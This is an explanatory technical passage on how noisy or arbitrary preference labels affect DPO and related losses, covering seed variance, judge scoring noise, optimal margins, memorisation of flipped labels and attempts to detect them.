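Training adds further noise, which retesting the finished model cannot reveal. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions. The standard deviation of 4.4 points is a crude estimate from three runs, but the 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or recipe. They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs for each recipe.

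*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, gives a smaller example from preference training. Two models trained with different seeds using SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, both scored 57.2% overall. Two trained with KTO, which learns from responses labelled good or bad, scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On one subset of 200 questions, the KTO models scored 35.0% and 41.5%. Two seeds per method are too few to say which method is noisier.

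Repeating a whole training run to measure how much scores vary takes a lot of compute. For pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to continue text, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the variation among the last saved checkpoints of a single run can serve as a proxy. They compared it with the variation between runs by training 20 models of 1 billion parameters with different starting weights or data orders. Benchmarks with more variation between checkpoints mostly had more variation between runs too (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). On ARC-Challenge, a science test, scores ranged over 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of one run. Whether the proxy also works for short preference-training runs is an open question.

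If two training scripts are equally good, a label based on one run of each is decided by chance. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, tested this by renaming a variable in a training script, which cannot improve the model. A check that compared one run of each version accepted the renamed script as an improvement 8 times out of 20. The standard deviation of the validation loss also varied tenfold between scripts, from 11 to 112 thousandths of a bit per byte. When developers pick the best of several candidates by score, the noisier ones are more likely to win by luck.

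Several projects used DPO to make generated programs faster. *Code-Optimise* (2024) and *CodeDPO* (2024) built pairs of fast and slow solutions from measured run times. *SkelDPO* (2026) runs each program 50 times before ranking the correct ones, which divides independent timing noise by about 7. Not all timing noise is independent, though. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) separates random delays in starting and scheduling a program from shifts that affect many measurements together, such as a change in server load or a software upgrade. If one program runs 50 times on a quiet server and the other runs 50 times on a busy one, the averages will be precise but the label may still be wrong. Alternating the two programs on the same machine exposes them to similar loads, so most of the shift cancels.

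### Estimating a noise floor

To estimate a noise floor, a developer scores the same responses several times, using the settings that will produce the training labels. Suppose the judge in the bread example scores each response four times, giving A 8.1, 7.8, 8.2 and 7.7, and B 8.0, 8.3, 7.6 and 8.1. The variance is 0.057 for A and 0.087 for B. The average variance is 0.072, so s is about 0.27 and the noise floor for single scores, √2·s, is about 0.38. B now has the higher average score by 0.05, but the noise in the difference between two four-score averages is 0.19, so it is still unclear which response the judge tends to score higher.

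Two responses are far too few for a reliable estimate. For a fixed number of calls, it is usually better to score many responses twice than a few responses many times. With two scores per response, the variance for each response is half the squared difference between them. The square root of the average variance over 200 responses estimates s with a standard error of about 5%, if the noise is roughly Gaussian. The sample should include the kinds of prompt that appear in the dataset, because one overall figure can hide very stable and very unstable categories. If the judge scores all responses to a prompt in a single query, the developer should repeat the whole query and measure the spread of the gaps between scores directly, since any noise the responses share cancels in those gaps.

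The same scores give an estimate of R. The variance among the average scores of different responses to one prompt combines the variance in true quality, τ², with leftover noise of s²/k, where k is the number of scores per response. Subtracting s²/k leaves an estimate of τ², which should then be averaged over many prompts.

Repeating an identical prompt misses everything that depends on its wording or on the order of the responses, so some of the repeats should vary both. What counts is the change in the gap. A stricter prompt that lowers both scores by a point leaves the label alone. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, separate these effects with a statistical model of a panel of judges. For item i, judge j and condition c, such as swapped order or a stricter rubric, they write

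log-odds that the judge prefers response A = a_j·q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + residual.

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference on the item, a_j is how closely the judge follows it, and b_j is the judge's general lean towards A. The effect of the condition is δ_c for the whole panel plus κ_jc for that judge. Ba and colleagues calculate the log-odds from the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible verdict, so they don't have to sample many verdicts to estimate how evenly a judge is split.

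Because of the winner's curse, estimating the gap in a best-versus-worst pair requires fresh scores. In a simulated contest by Zanolini and Le, the accepted changes had a true total gain of 3,194 units, but the runs used to select them gave an estimate of 6,974. Scoring the selected responses again and discarding the first scores removes this error.

### More scores or more pairs

A developer with a fixed scoring budget can score each response several times or score more pairs once each. Averaging k independent scores divides the noise by √k. With s = 1 and a true gap of 0.5, four scores per response reduce the chance of a flip from 36% to 24%. The eight scores this takes could instead label four pairs once each.

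Under the rule for random flips, a pair with flip chance ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a pair whose label is certain. Four pairs scored once each are worth 4 × 0.276² = 0.305 of such a pair, while one pair scored four times is worth 0.521² = 0.271. Scoring four pairs once is therefore slightly better if new pairs cost nothing to produce. The table repeats the calculation for larger gaps. Its last column gives the break-even cost of producing a response, as a multiple of the cost of one score. Above that cost, repeated scoring is better.

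| True gap (s = 1) | Flip chance, scored once | Flip chance, average of four | Four pairs scored once | One pair scored four times | Break-even cost of a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36% | 24% | 0.305 | 0.271 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 24% | 8% | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.2% | 2.84 | 0.99 | 6.6 |

If new pairs cost nothing extra, adding them is better than repeated scoring at every gap. The advantage grows with the gap, because repeated scoring can do little to improve a label that is already 92% reliable. When the gap is small, the advantage is so slight that even a modest cost for new pairs reverses it. That cost should include training, since training on four pairs takes four times as much computation as training on one. When the responses are long and the judge is a cheap model, repeated scoring can easily be worth it for closely matched responses. When a person has to read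 every response, scoring usually costs more than generation, which favours new pairs unless the gaps are very small.

The figures from *The Coin Flip Judge?* show a larger gap between repeating a comparison and comparing new pairs. If the judge compares one pair eleven times, the majority verdict has a 5% chance of differing from the judge's usual verdict, so that pair is worth 0.81 clean pairs. If it compares eleven different pairs once each, every verdict has a 13.6% chance of differing, but together the pairs are worth 5.8 clean pairs. Taking the majority of 11 is therefore poor value for a training set unless pairs are very expensive. It makes more sense for an evaluation on a fixed set of 100 questions, because the developer needs the right verdict on those particular questions and cannot swap them for new ones.

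All of this assumes that repeated scores have independent errors. If the errors in any two scores of the same response have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k scores is

s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

which never falls below ρ·s². Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between the errors of repeated votes from one judge on LLMBar, counting a vote as an error when it disagreed with the benchmark's label. It was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent ones, and at 0.7 about as much as 1.3. Qwen3-1.7B matched the benchmark's labels 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

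Averaging can make labels worse when the scores are consistently biased. In the earlier length example, the better but shorter response loses 64% of the time with single scores and 76% of the time with four scores averaged. Averaging reduces the random noise that sometimes let the better response win, but it doesn't reduce the bias.

It therefore makes sense to change something between repeats. If a judge favours whichever response comes first, reversing the order on a second call cancels much of that advantage. Adding judges from other model families may reduce biases specific to one family, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have with independent errors. Ba and colleagues report that majority votes were wrong on 19–37% of items across five benchmarks. The rate was 34% on Chatbot Arena, where 17 judges voted and human preferences served as the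 correct answers. Some of those errors are in the human labels. *The Coin Flip Judge?* puts agreement between people on Chatbot Arena at 66%, and at that level even a judge that always identified the majority preference would appear wrong on about 22% of pairs.

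## What the loss does with a wrong or arbitrary label

A flipped label reaches the model only through the gradient of the loss. On a single pair the DPO loss is −log σ(z), and its derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − 1, which equals −σ(−z). The margin z is β times a difference in log-probabilities, so a training step on the pair moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−z) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)],

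where ∇ is the gradient with respect to those parameters. The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−z) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pulls, and it equals the trained model's own probability that the label is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate if they left this weight out.

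### How hard each pair pulls

At the first training step z is 0 for every pair, so every weight is 0.5. In the bread example, a pair whose scores differ by 0.1 points starts with the same weight as a pair whose scores differ by 5. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* about a method that trains in rounds. At the start of each round the latest model becomes the new reference, so every weight returns to 0.5, whatever the model learned in earlier rounds.

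Steps with equal weights can still differ in size, because the bracket also varies. If two responses share most of their words, much of the bracket cancels and the step is small. But two equally good explanations of why bread rises may share almost no sentences, and then an arbitrary label produces a full-sized step.

As training goes on, the weight falls to 0.12 on a pair with z = 2 and rises to 0.88 on a pair with z = −2. This gives near-ties more influence. The model soon gets the clear wins right, so their weights drop, but what it learns from other pairs doesn't move a near-tie's margin far from 0. A near-tie therefore keeps a weight of about 0.5, four times that of a clear win at z = 2, until the model fits its label.

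Flipped pairs can end up with the largest weights. If the model learns from many other pairs that accurate explanations are better, it will also favour the accurate response in a pair whose label points the other way, which makes z negative there. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, warn that mislabelled pairs often fall in this region, where the gradient is largest. A large weight doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because correctly labelled pairs that the model still gets wrong also have large weights. The model has most to learn from those correctly labelled pairs.

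*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion and calls the quality of the reference model the only safety net. Even the reference model gives no protection at the start of training, because the margin measures how far the model has moved from the reference model, not which response the reference model gave a higher probability. In the earlier example, the reference model gave B a log-probability of −110 and A −120, yet the label favouring A still starts with a weight of 0.5.

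Houliston and colleagues also note that the gradient of a log-probability involves dividing by the probability itself. The downward push on a rejected response therefore doesn't fade as the response becomes rare. When the label is flipped, the better response keeps losing probability.

### The best margin when labels are noisy

Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the model favours the better response in every pair by a margin of 2. Each correctly labelled pair then has a weight of 0.12, and each flipped pair has a weight of 0.88. The flipped pairs have nearly twice the total weight of the correct ones (0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18, against 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.10), so training reduces the margin until the two totals are equal.

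To find the balance point in general, let z be the margin in favour of the better response, whichever way the label points, and let q be the probability that a label on this pair favours that response. The pull towards it is q·σ(−z) and the pull away from it is (1 − q)·σ(z). Since σ(z) / σ(−z) = e^z, the two are equal when

z = log(q / (1 − q)).

With 20% of labels flipped, q is 0.8 and the margin settles at 1.39. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization* derives the same optimum for clean and noisy labels. At this margin, the model's probability that the response is better, σ(z), equals q, the fraction of labels that favour it.

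Random flips at a rate of ε change a clean preference p into q = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p. A clean preference of 0.9 has a best margin of 2.20. A flip rate of 20% lowers the preference to 0.74 and the best margin to 1.05. The table gives other cases, including the two gaps from the bread example under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Clean preference for the better response | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
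|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% (true gap 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99.3% (true gap 5) | 5.00 | 2.14 | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Label flips shrink every margin but don't change its sign as long as the flip rate ε is below ½. The formula for q can be rearranged as q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½), so q stays on the same side of ½ as p. A model at this optimum would make less confident predictions but would still order every pair correctly. The strongest preferences lose the largest share of their margin because no margin can exceed log((1 − ε) / ε). At a flip rate of 20%, the clear win loses 73% of its margin and the near-tie loses 40%. Wang and colleagues show that the clean margins can be calculated from the noisy ones if ε is known, and some of the corrected losses use this idea.

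Gaussian scoring noise also preserves the sign of the best margin, because it flips fewer than half of a pair's labels no matter how large it is. When the true gap is 1, doubling the standard deviation s of the noise in each score from 1 to 2 lowers the best margin from 1.15 to 0.57.

Removing the noise altogether would not give sensible margins either. A noiseless judge would label a pair the same way every time, so q would be 1 and the best margin infinite, whether the true gap was 0.1 or 5. With s = 0.3, 59% of labels favour the better response at a gap of 0.1 and 99% at a gap of 1, which gives best margins of 0.38 and 4.7. With some noise, labels split more evenly when the gap is smaller, so the split gives information about the size of the gap, which the developer discarded along with the scores.

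Systematic noise can reverse the sign of the best margin. The earlier judge, for example, adds 1.5 points to the longer response. With s = 1 and a true gap of 1, q is 0.96 and the best margin is 3.22 if the better response is longer. If the worse response is longer, q is 0.36 and the best margin is −0.57, so a model that fits the labels perfectly ranks the worse response higher. If the judge has the same bias but is more consistent, with s = 0.3, the best margin when the worse response is longer is −2.00.

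The reversal can also happen when every flip rate is below one half, if noise reverses votes for one response more often than votes for the other. Suppose 60% of clean votes favour the better response, and noise reverses 30% of those votes but only 10% of the votes for the worse one. Then the better response's share of the noisy votes is q = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the best margin is negative. Close pairs are the easiest to reverse this way because their clean votes are nearly balanced.

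### One label per pair

The reassuring results above treat q as a frequency, but a pair labelled once gives only a single outcome. The pair's own loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows in the labelled direction, with no finite minimum, whether the label is right, flipped or arbitrary.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, describe this as a problem of small samples. If 80% of people would prefer one response, a few votes can easily be unanimous, and the DPO optimum then gives the response with no votes a probability of zero. Votes on such a pair are unanimous 11% of the time with ten votes, 33% with five, 52% with three, and always with one.

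They also found in small simulations that DPO drove the probability of a response to zero if it never won a comparison. They expect many such responses wherever the possible responses far outnumber the data. This is normal in preference datasets, where a typical rejected response appears in one pair and loses.

Similarity between pairs can limit the harm from wrong labels. Consider 100 pairs, each from a different prompt, in which one response has a worked example and the other doesn't, and 74 of the labels favour the worked example. A model that could learn only one margin for all 100 pairs would settle at 1.05, the optimum for q = 0.74. The 26 contrary labels would lower its confidence but do no other harm. A model that could learn a separate margin for every pair would push 74 margins towards plus infinity and 26 towards minus infinity, and would learn nothing it could use on a new prompt.

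A language model has enough parameters to learn the shared rule and also fit individual labels, and doing both lowers the loss. In this example the average loss starts at 0.69. Learning the shared rule lowers it to 0.57, and fitting every label individually lowers it from there to 0. For a set of near-ties with q = 0.525, a shared rule can lower the average loss by only about 0.001, and the remaining reduction of 0.69 can come only from fitting individual labels. Because the loss reaches its minimum when the model fits every label, including the wrong ones, protection depends on the model learning shared rules first and on training ending before it memorises the exceptions. How far language models go in memorising them is an empirical question.

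One way to avoid the problem is to replace the one-way label with a soft label, a target between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that one response is better. The theoretical version of the method that Tsai and colleagues studied does this, with targets based on expected win rates. The practical version uses one-way labels and keeps only pairs with a large score gap, on the reasoning that their soft targets would be close to 1. Tsai and colleagues caution that a large score gap is only a proxy for a target close to 1. For a near-tie, the proper target is close to ½, so a one-way label is a poor substitute.

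### Why the penalty for straying doesn't help enough

If the rewards are finite, the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the effect of each pair, including one with a bad label, because the best change in the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities is the reward gap divided by β. This penalty is usually called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures the distance. Rafailov and colleagues explain that in two-step training it also keeps the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in what the model writes.

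In DPO, however, the reward gap comes from the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is the log-odds of the preference, which is 2.2 when 90% of labels agree, 4.6 at 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and infinite at 100%. A rise in agreement from 99% to 99.9% therefore widens the gap as much as a rise from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this weakens the penalty as the labels look more certain. If each pair has only one label, agreement is total on every pair, and no finite β can balance the infinite reward gap.

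The same labels would also imply infinite rewards in the two-step method, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model never fits them that closely, partly because developers regularise it. The KL penalty therefore competes with a finite reward. DPO loses this protection, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) similarly notes that DPO turns a flipped pair, or one with no real preference between its responses, directly into a gradient on the language model.

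The evidence from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues comes from toy problems. In one simulation there were three possible responses, no prompt, and three labels that ranked the responses in a consistent order. After 18,000 steps, DPO gave essentially all the probability to the top response at every penalty strength tested. Each response had its own parameter, so there was no averaging across responses, and training ran far longer relative to the amount of data than a normal preference-training run. The simulation therefore shows what the loss converges to if training continues indefinitely. The researchers mention early stopping as a way to limit the overfitting.

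β can't make the optimum finite, but it changes how quickly a label's influence fades. Suppose training has raised the log-ratio between the chosen and the rejected response by 20. At β = 0.01 the margin is 0.2 and the weight is still 0.45. At β = 0.1 the weight is 0.12, and at β = 0.5 it is practically zero. With a larger β, a bad label therefore moves the model less far before its influence fades. β also multiplies the whole gradient, but Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients and removes most of the effect of a constant factor.

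The derivation mentioned earlier from *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* treats the strength of the KL penalty as separate from β. With that strength fixed, noisier annotators imply a smaller β, although a larger one might seem natural. If careless annotators still agree 90% of the time, the true gap must be large, so the model should move further. This reasoning is sound when the 90% is a real frequency. When each pair has only one label, a smaller β lets each label, right or wrong, move the model further.

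### Finite targets: IPO and the hinge loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO as a remedy. Its objective rewards the model for the probability that its response wins, rather than the log-odds. According to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the KL penalty stays effective in IPO because this probability cannot exceed 1. The hinge loss stops pushing the two responses apart once the margin between them reaches a threshold, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes adjustable. With the threshold at 1, the three losses treat a label as follows.

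| Loss | Pull at z = −2 | Pull at z = 0 | Pull at z = 2 | Best margin, q = 0.9 | Best margin, q = 0.74 | Best margin, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 2.20 | 1.05 | infinite |
| IPO | 5 | 1 | −3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pulls can be compared only within a row, because the learning rate can offset a difference in scale between rows. A negative pull means the loss pushes the margin back down.

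IPO's best margin under repeated labels is q − ½, so random flips at rate ε multiply it by exactly 1 − 2ε. With a single label, the margin stops at ½. This limits how far one bad label can move the model, but it doesn't limit the gradient, which at z = −2 is five times its starting value. Squared losses are known to be sensitive to outliers. That sensitivity is less of a danger here than the table suggests, because IPO's best margins lie between −½ and ½, and at −½ the gradient has only doubled.

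The protection that the finite target gives depends on β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider a case with two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, in which one always wins. DPO's optimum gives the winner a probability of 1 at any β. IPO's gives it σ(1 / (2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 but 99.3% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, an arbitrary label could therefore still reduce a good response's probability from 50% to 0.7%.

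The hinge loss behaves like a majority vote. Its best margin is 1 whenever more than half of the labels favour a response, so random flips at a rate below 50% don't shrink the margin, but a 52.5% preference gets the same margin as a 99.3% one. With a single label, the margin also stops at 1, which at β = 0.1 lets the log-ratio change by 10, twice as much as under IPO. Once a pair reaches this margin, its gradient is zero, and only training on other pairs can move the margin further.

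A fixed target also limits what the model learns from correct labels. At β = 0.1, IPO trains the model to raise the log-ratio by 5 on every pair. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this, the model can reach zero loss and still give the rejected response the higher probability. In the bread example, the reference model favours B over A by 10, so IPO stops with B still ahead by 5. This is fortunate if the label favouring A is wrong, but if the label is right, the model has made only half the change it needed to make.

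There is also a kind of drift that IPO doesn't limit. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. Suppose training lowers A's log-probability from −120 to −125 and B's from −110 to −120. A has fallen by 5 less than B, so the margin is ½ and the IPO loss is zero. Yet A is now about 150 times less likely than before and B about 22,000 times less likely, and the lost probability has gone to other responses, which nobody compared.

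## Whether the model learns the noise

With enough training, a model will fit the wrong labels in its data too. But preference training usually stops after a few epochs (passes over the data), so the question is how much noise the model learns in that time.

### Planted flips

To test whether a model learns the noise, researchers swap the chosen and rejected responses in a known share of pairs, train on the altered data, and check how the model orders the swapped pairs. If they swap 20% of the pairs, a model that has learned the true preferences perfectly, without memorising individual labels, will agree with 80% of its training labels and order every swapped pair correctly, whereas a model that has memorised every label will agree with all of them. As a model memorises the swapped labels, its training accuracy rises above 80%, and its accuracy on held-out pairs with clean labels usually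 falls.

A model can match a false label by mistake without having memorised it, so the test needs a baseline. A model that orders 65% of clean held-out pairs correctly would order about 35% of planted flips by their false labels even if it had memorised none of them. If it orders 60% of them that way, memorisation accounts for the extra 25 percentage points. The model would otherwise have ordered 65% of the flips correctly, so it has memorised about 38% of them (25/65).

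*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) examines how multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, memorise wrong labels when trained to classify examples. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the networks still predicted the correct label for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five epochs. Even when 80% were wrong, they did so for 83%. Accuracy on clean test data peaked between epochs 3 and 6, memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and after 200 epochs the networks reproduced 96–98% of the false labels. For a few epochs, the networks had therefore learned the general pattern without yet memorising the false labels. A language model may go through a similar period, but we can't infer its length from these epoch counts, because a language model is far larger and starts from pretraining.

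### Evidence from short training runs

As described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of misordered pairs by the time validation loss was lowest. They measured this on 1,000 of the pairs Pythia 2.8B was trained on, over five epochs on Anthropic's conversation data. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had begun to rise. If correct labels rarely reversed a wrong ranking while validation loss was still falling, wrong labels probably rarely reversed a correct one.

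However, Chen and colleagues did not deliberately flip any labels, and they ranked responses by raw probability. A model can learn a false label, as measured by its DPO margin, well before that ranking reverses. Reversals were rare, so training had not yet made many worse responses more probable than better ones, but the false labels could still have affected the model.

*PLC-DPO* introduces a method that uses DPO margins to guess which labels are wrong and corrects for them during training. The method gives each pair a flip weight, which is high when the margin contradicts the label. In a run with 20% of labels deliberately flipped, the mean flip weight was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others. The AUROC was 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen flipped pair had a 73% chance of having a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unflipped pair, compared with 50% for guessing.

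That signal is real but modest. If the evidence for a flip were Gaussian with the same spread in both groups, a threshold that caught half of the flips would also flag 19% of the unmodified pairs. Because there are four times as many unmodified pairs as flipped ones, only 39% of the flagged pairs would be flips.

The result is also better evidence that the model learned general preferences than that it did not memorise labels. The weights appear to come from a single epoch, in which the model evaluated each pair before training on it and so could not yet have memorised that pair's label. PLC-DPO also counteracts suspected flips, so plain DPO would probably fit more of them.

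*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* recalculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the final model, which had trained on every pair twice. By then the average correction was almost identical on flipped and unmodified pairs (a ratio of 0.99 to 1.02). Memorised flips would produce this pattern. But the correction also depends on how confident the method is, so the two papers measure slightly different quantities, and the comparison doesn't prove that memorisation was the cause.

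The separation also depends on which pairs have flipped labels. When the PLC-DPO researchers flipped labels among what they call hard pairs, the AUROC was 0.29 at a flip rate of 5%, 0.49 at 20% and 0.59 at 30%. An AUROC below 0.5 means the flipped labels tend to look more trustworthy than the unmodified ones. This may be because the model's margins already contradicted the original labels on hard pairs, so flipping those labels made them match the margins.

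### More epochs and larger models

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compares one and two epochs of ordinary DPO. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels in 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the pairs, and measured its preference accuracy on held-out pairs with unflipped labels.

| Training | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
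|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 64.7% | 65.5% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Two epochs | 66.7% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

After one epoch, the flips had not visibly reduced accuracy. The second epoch raised accuracy by 2 points when the labels were clean, left it unchanged at a flip rate of 10%, and lowered it by 0.9 and 0.6 points at the higher rates. We would expect this pattern if the model had begun to memorise flips in the second epoch, but it is only a hint, because the differences are small and each setting had only three seeds. LoRA, the training method, adjusts a small set of added weights, which may limit memorisation. Win rates fell with each increase in the flip rate, so stable accuracy doesn't mean the flips were harmless.

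Reward models can deteriorate much faster. The company Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch over the same data. It therefore trains for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality pairs, then moves to about 350,000 better ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), however, trained a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B for five epochs with half of its labels replaced by arbitrary ones. The model still scored 75.7% on RewardBench, a set of preference tests, compared with 84.3% without added noise and 53.2% when every label was random. It had therefore learned something general from the informative half. It may also have memorised many of the arbitrary labels, which a test on new pairs can't detect directly.

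*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that a network can learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it at the same time. Liu and Lu trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, but replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. The weights of each neuron formed a wave-like pattern. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, the network answered new sums almost perfectly, even after training on 80% wrong answers. Without this filtering, its output was much worse because the memorised answers obscured the rule.

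The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones, whereas the multilayer perceptrons above did the opposite. Liu and Lu suggest that wrong labels can have a larger gradient per example when every training step uses the whole dataset. They found the same order on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

This order probably doesn't carry over to ordinary preference training, which uses small batches, starts from a pretrained model and stops after a few epochs. The arithmetic networks trained for up to 200,000 epochs. DPO's loss also gives every pair the same weight at the first step, so it doesn't favour flipped pairs at the start. Liu and Lu also found that larger networks memorise faster, which seems more likely to apply, and they note that this agrees with results from large language models. Less data should also make memorisation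 easier, as in the three-label simulation by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that reward models prioritise memorising pairs with large margins. If they memorise near-ties last, stopping training early should avoid much of the noise in those labels. The paper instead recommends objectives that encourage models to memorise low-margin pairs too. That could help when a small margin reflects a subtle distinction that depends on context, but it would teach the model noise when the label is close to random.

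Houliston and colleagues expect near-ties to cause more problems once a model starts to overfit, because the model is then likely to have negative margins on some of them, which produce large gradients. They derive this from the loss function and don't measure it on known near-ties.

### What one label can reveal

A developer may be able to use a model's margins to find wrong labels that the model hasn't yet memorised. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* derives a limit on how well this can work. In its simplest setting, an annotator votes according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, and an error may then reverse the vote. A label can therefore be flipped, meaning that it favours the worse response, even if no error reversed the vote, because the annotator sometimes votes honestly for that response.

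Let d be the true margin, the one that gives the correct Bradley–Terry probability for the pair. Suppose a developer somehow knows d, and votes are equally likely to be honest or reversed. The best rule is to call a vote reversed when it contradicts the sign of d. An honest vote contradicts it with probability σ(−|d|), and a reversed vote agrees with it with the same probability. The rule is therefore wrong with probability

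1 / (1 + e^|d|).

That is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 5% at a margin of 3.

Reversed votes are usually less common than honest ones, which makes them harder to identify. If 20% of votes are reversed, a vote that contradicts the true margin is more likely to be honest than reversed whenever |d| is below log 4, or about 1.39. The last column of the table gives the chance that such a vote is reversed.

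| True margin, \|d\| | Error of the best rule, half of votes reversed | Chance that a contradicting vote is reversed, 20% of votes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 29% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 12% | 65% |
| 3 | 5% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 97% |

So no algorithm can reliably tell honest votes from reversed ones on near-ties when each pair has only one label. In practice the problem is worse, because developers don't know d and have to use the trained model's margin, which can easily have the wrong sign on a near-tie. More votes on the same pair would show which response people usually prefer, which matters more for training than whether the first vote was reversed.

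Finding every reversed vote in a dataset is harder still. The paper proves that it can be done with n pairs if the true margin on every pair is slightly above log n. For the 19,852 pairs in its experiment, log n is 9.9. At that margin, an honest vote goes to the worse response about once in 20,000 pairs, so we would still expect about one honest vote in the dataset to look reversed. Few real pairs can be that clear-cut. The clear win in the bread example, with a margin of 5, would get an honest vote for the worse response about once in 150 pairs.

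### Detection in practice

RW-DPO flags a pair when the model's margin contradicts the label strongly enough. It produced the following results in two-epoch training runs with some labels deliberately flipped.

| Flip rate | Pairs flagged | Flips found | Clean pairs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| 20% | 15% | 31% | 11% | 40% |
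| 30% | 18% | 30% | 13% | 50% |

If pairs were flagged at random, the last column would equal the flip rate, so the method did about twice as well as chance. But it missed about 70% of the flips, and at least half of the pairs it flagged were unflipped. Under the Gaussian assumption above, these figures correspond to an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.70, close to the 0.73 for PLC-DPO.

Detection was much better in the paper's simulations of a simple linear model. When flips fell only on pairs with true margins of at least 3.5, RW-DPO found 95% of them and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean pairs. The language model's margins are less accurate than those in the simulation, and the flips in its training data fell on all kinds of pairs, including near-ties.

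*Learning Where It Matters* found a similarly weak separation between flipped and clean labels with another method, which gives less weight to pairs whose labels look fragile. Planted flips made up 30.1% of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9% of the fifth with the highest. Most pairs in the lowest fifth were still clean, and the paper warns against using its weights to classify labels as right or wrong.

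Some of the "wrongly flagged" pairs may have been mislabeled from the start. In *PLC-DPO*, an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and the flip weights predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.78. But two models can agree because they share a bias, so this doesn't show that 22.9% of the labels were wrong.

### Learning a bias in the labels

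Deliberately flipping random labels tests whether a model memorises individual labels. Systematic noise also gives the model a general pattern to learn. If a judge favours longer responses, the model can reduce its loss on thousands of pairs by learning to prefer longer responses, without memorising any of the pairs.

Early stopping gives little protection against a judge's consistent bias, such as a taste for length, because a model may learn it as quickly as a real preference. Held-out accuracy won't reveal the bias either if the same judge labelled the training and held-out pairs, because a model that learns it will improve on both. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* likewise warns that shortcuts specific to one dataset can inflate the scores of reward models.

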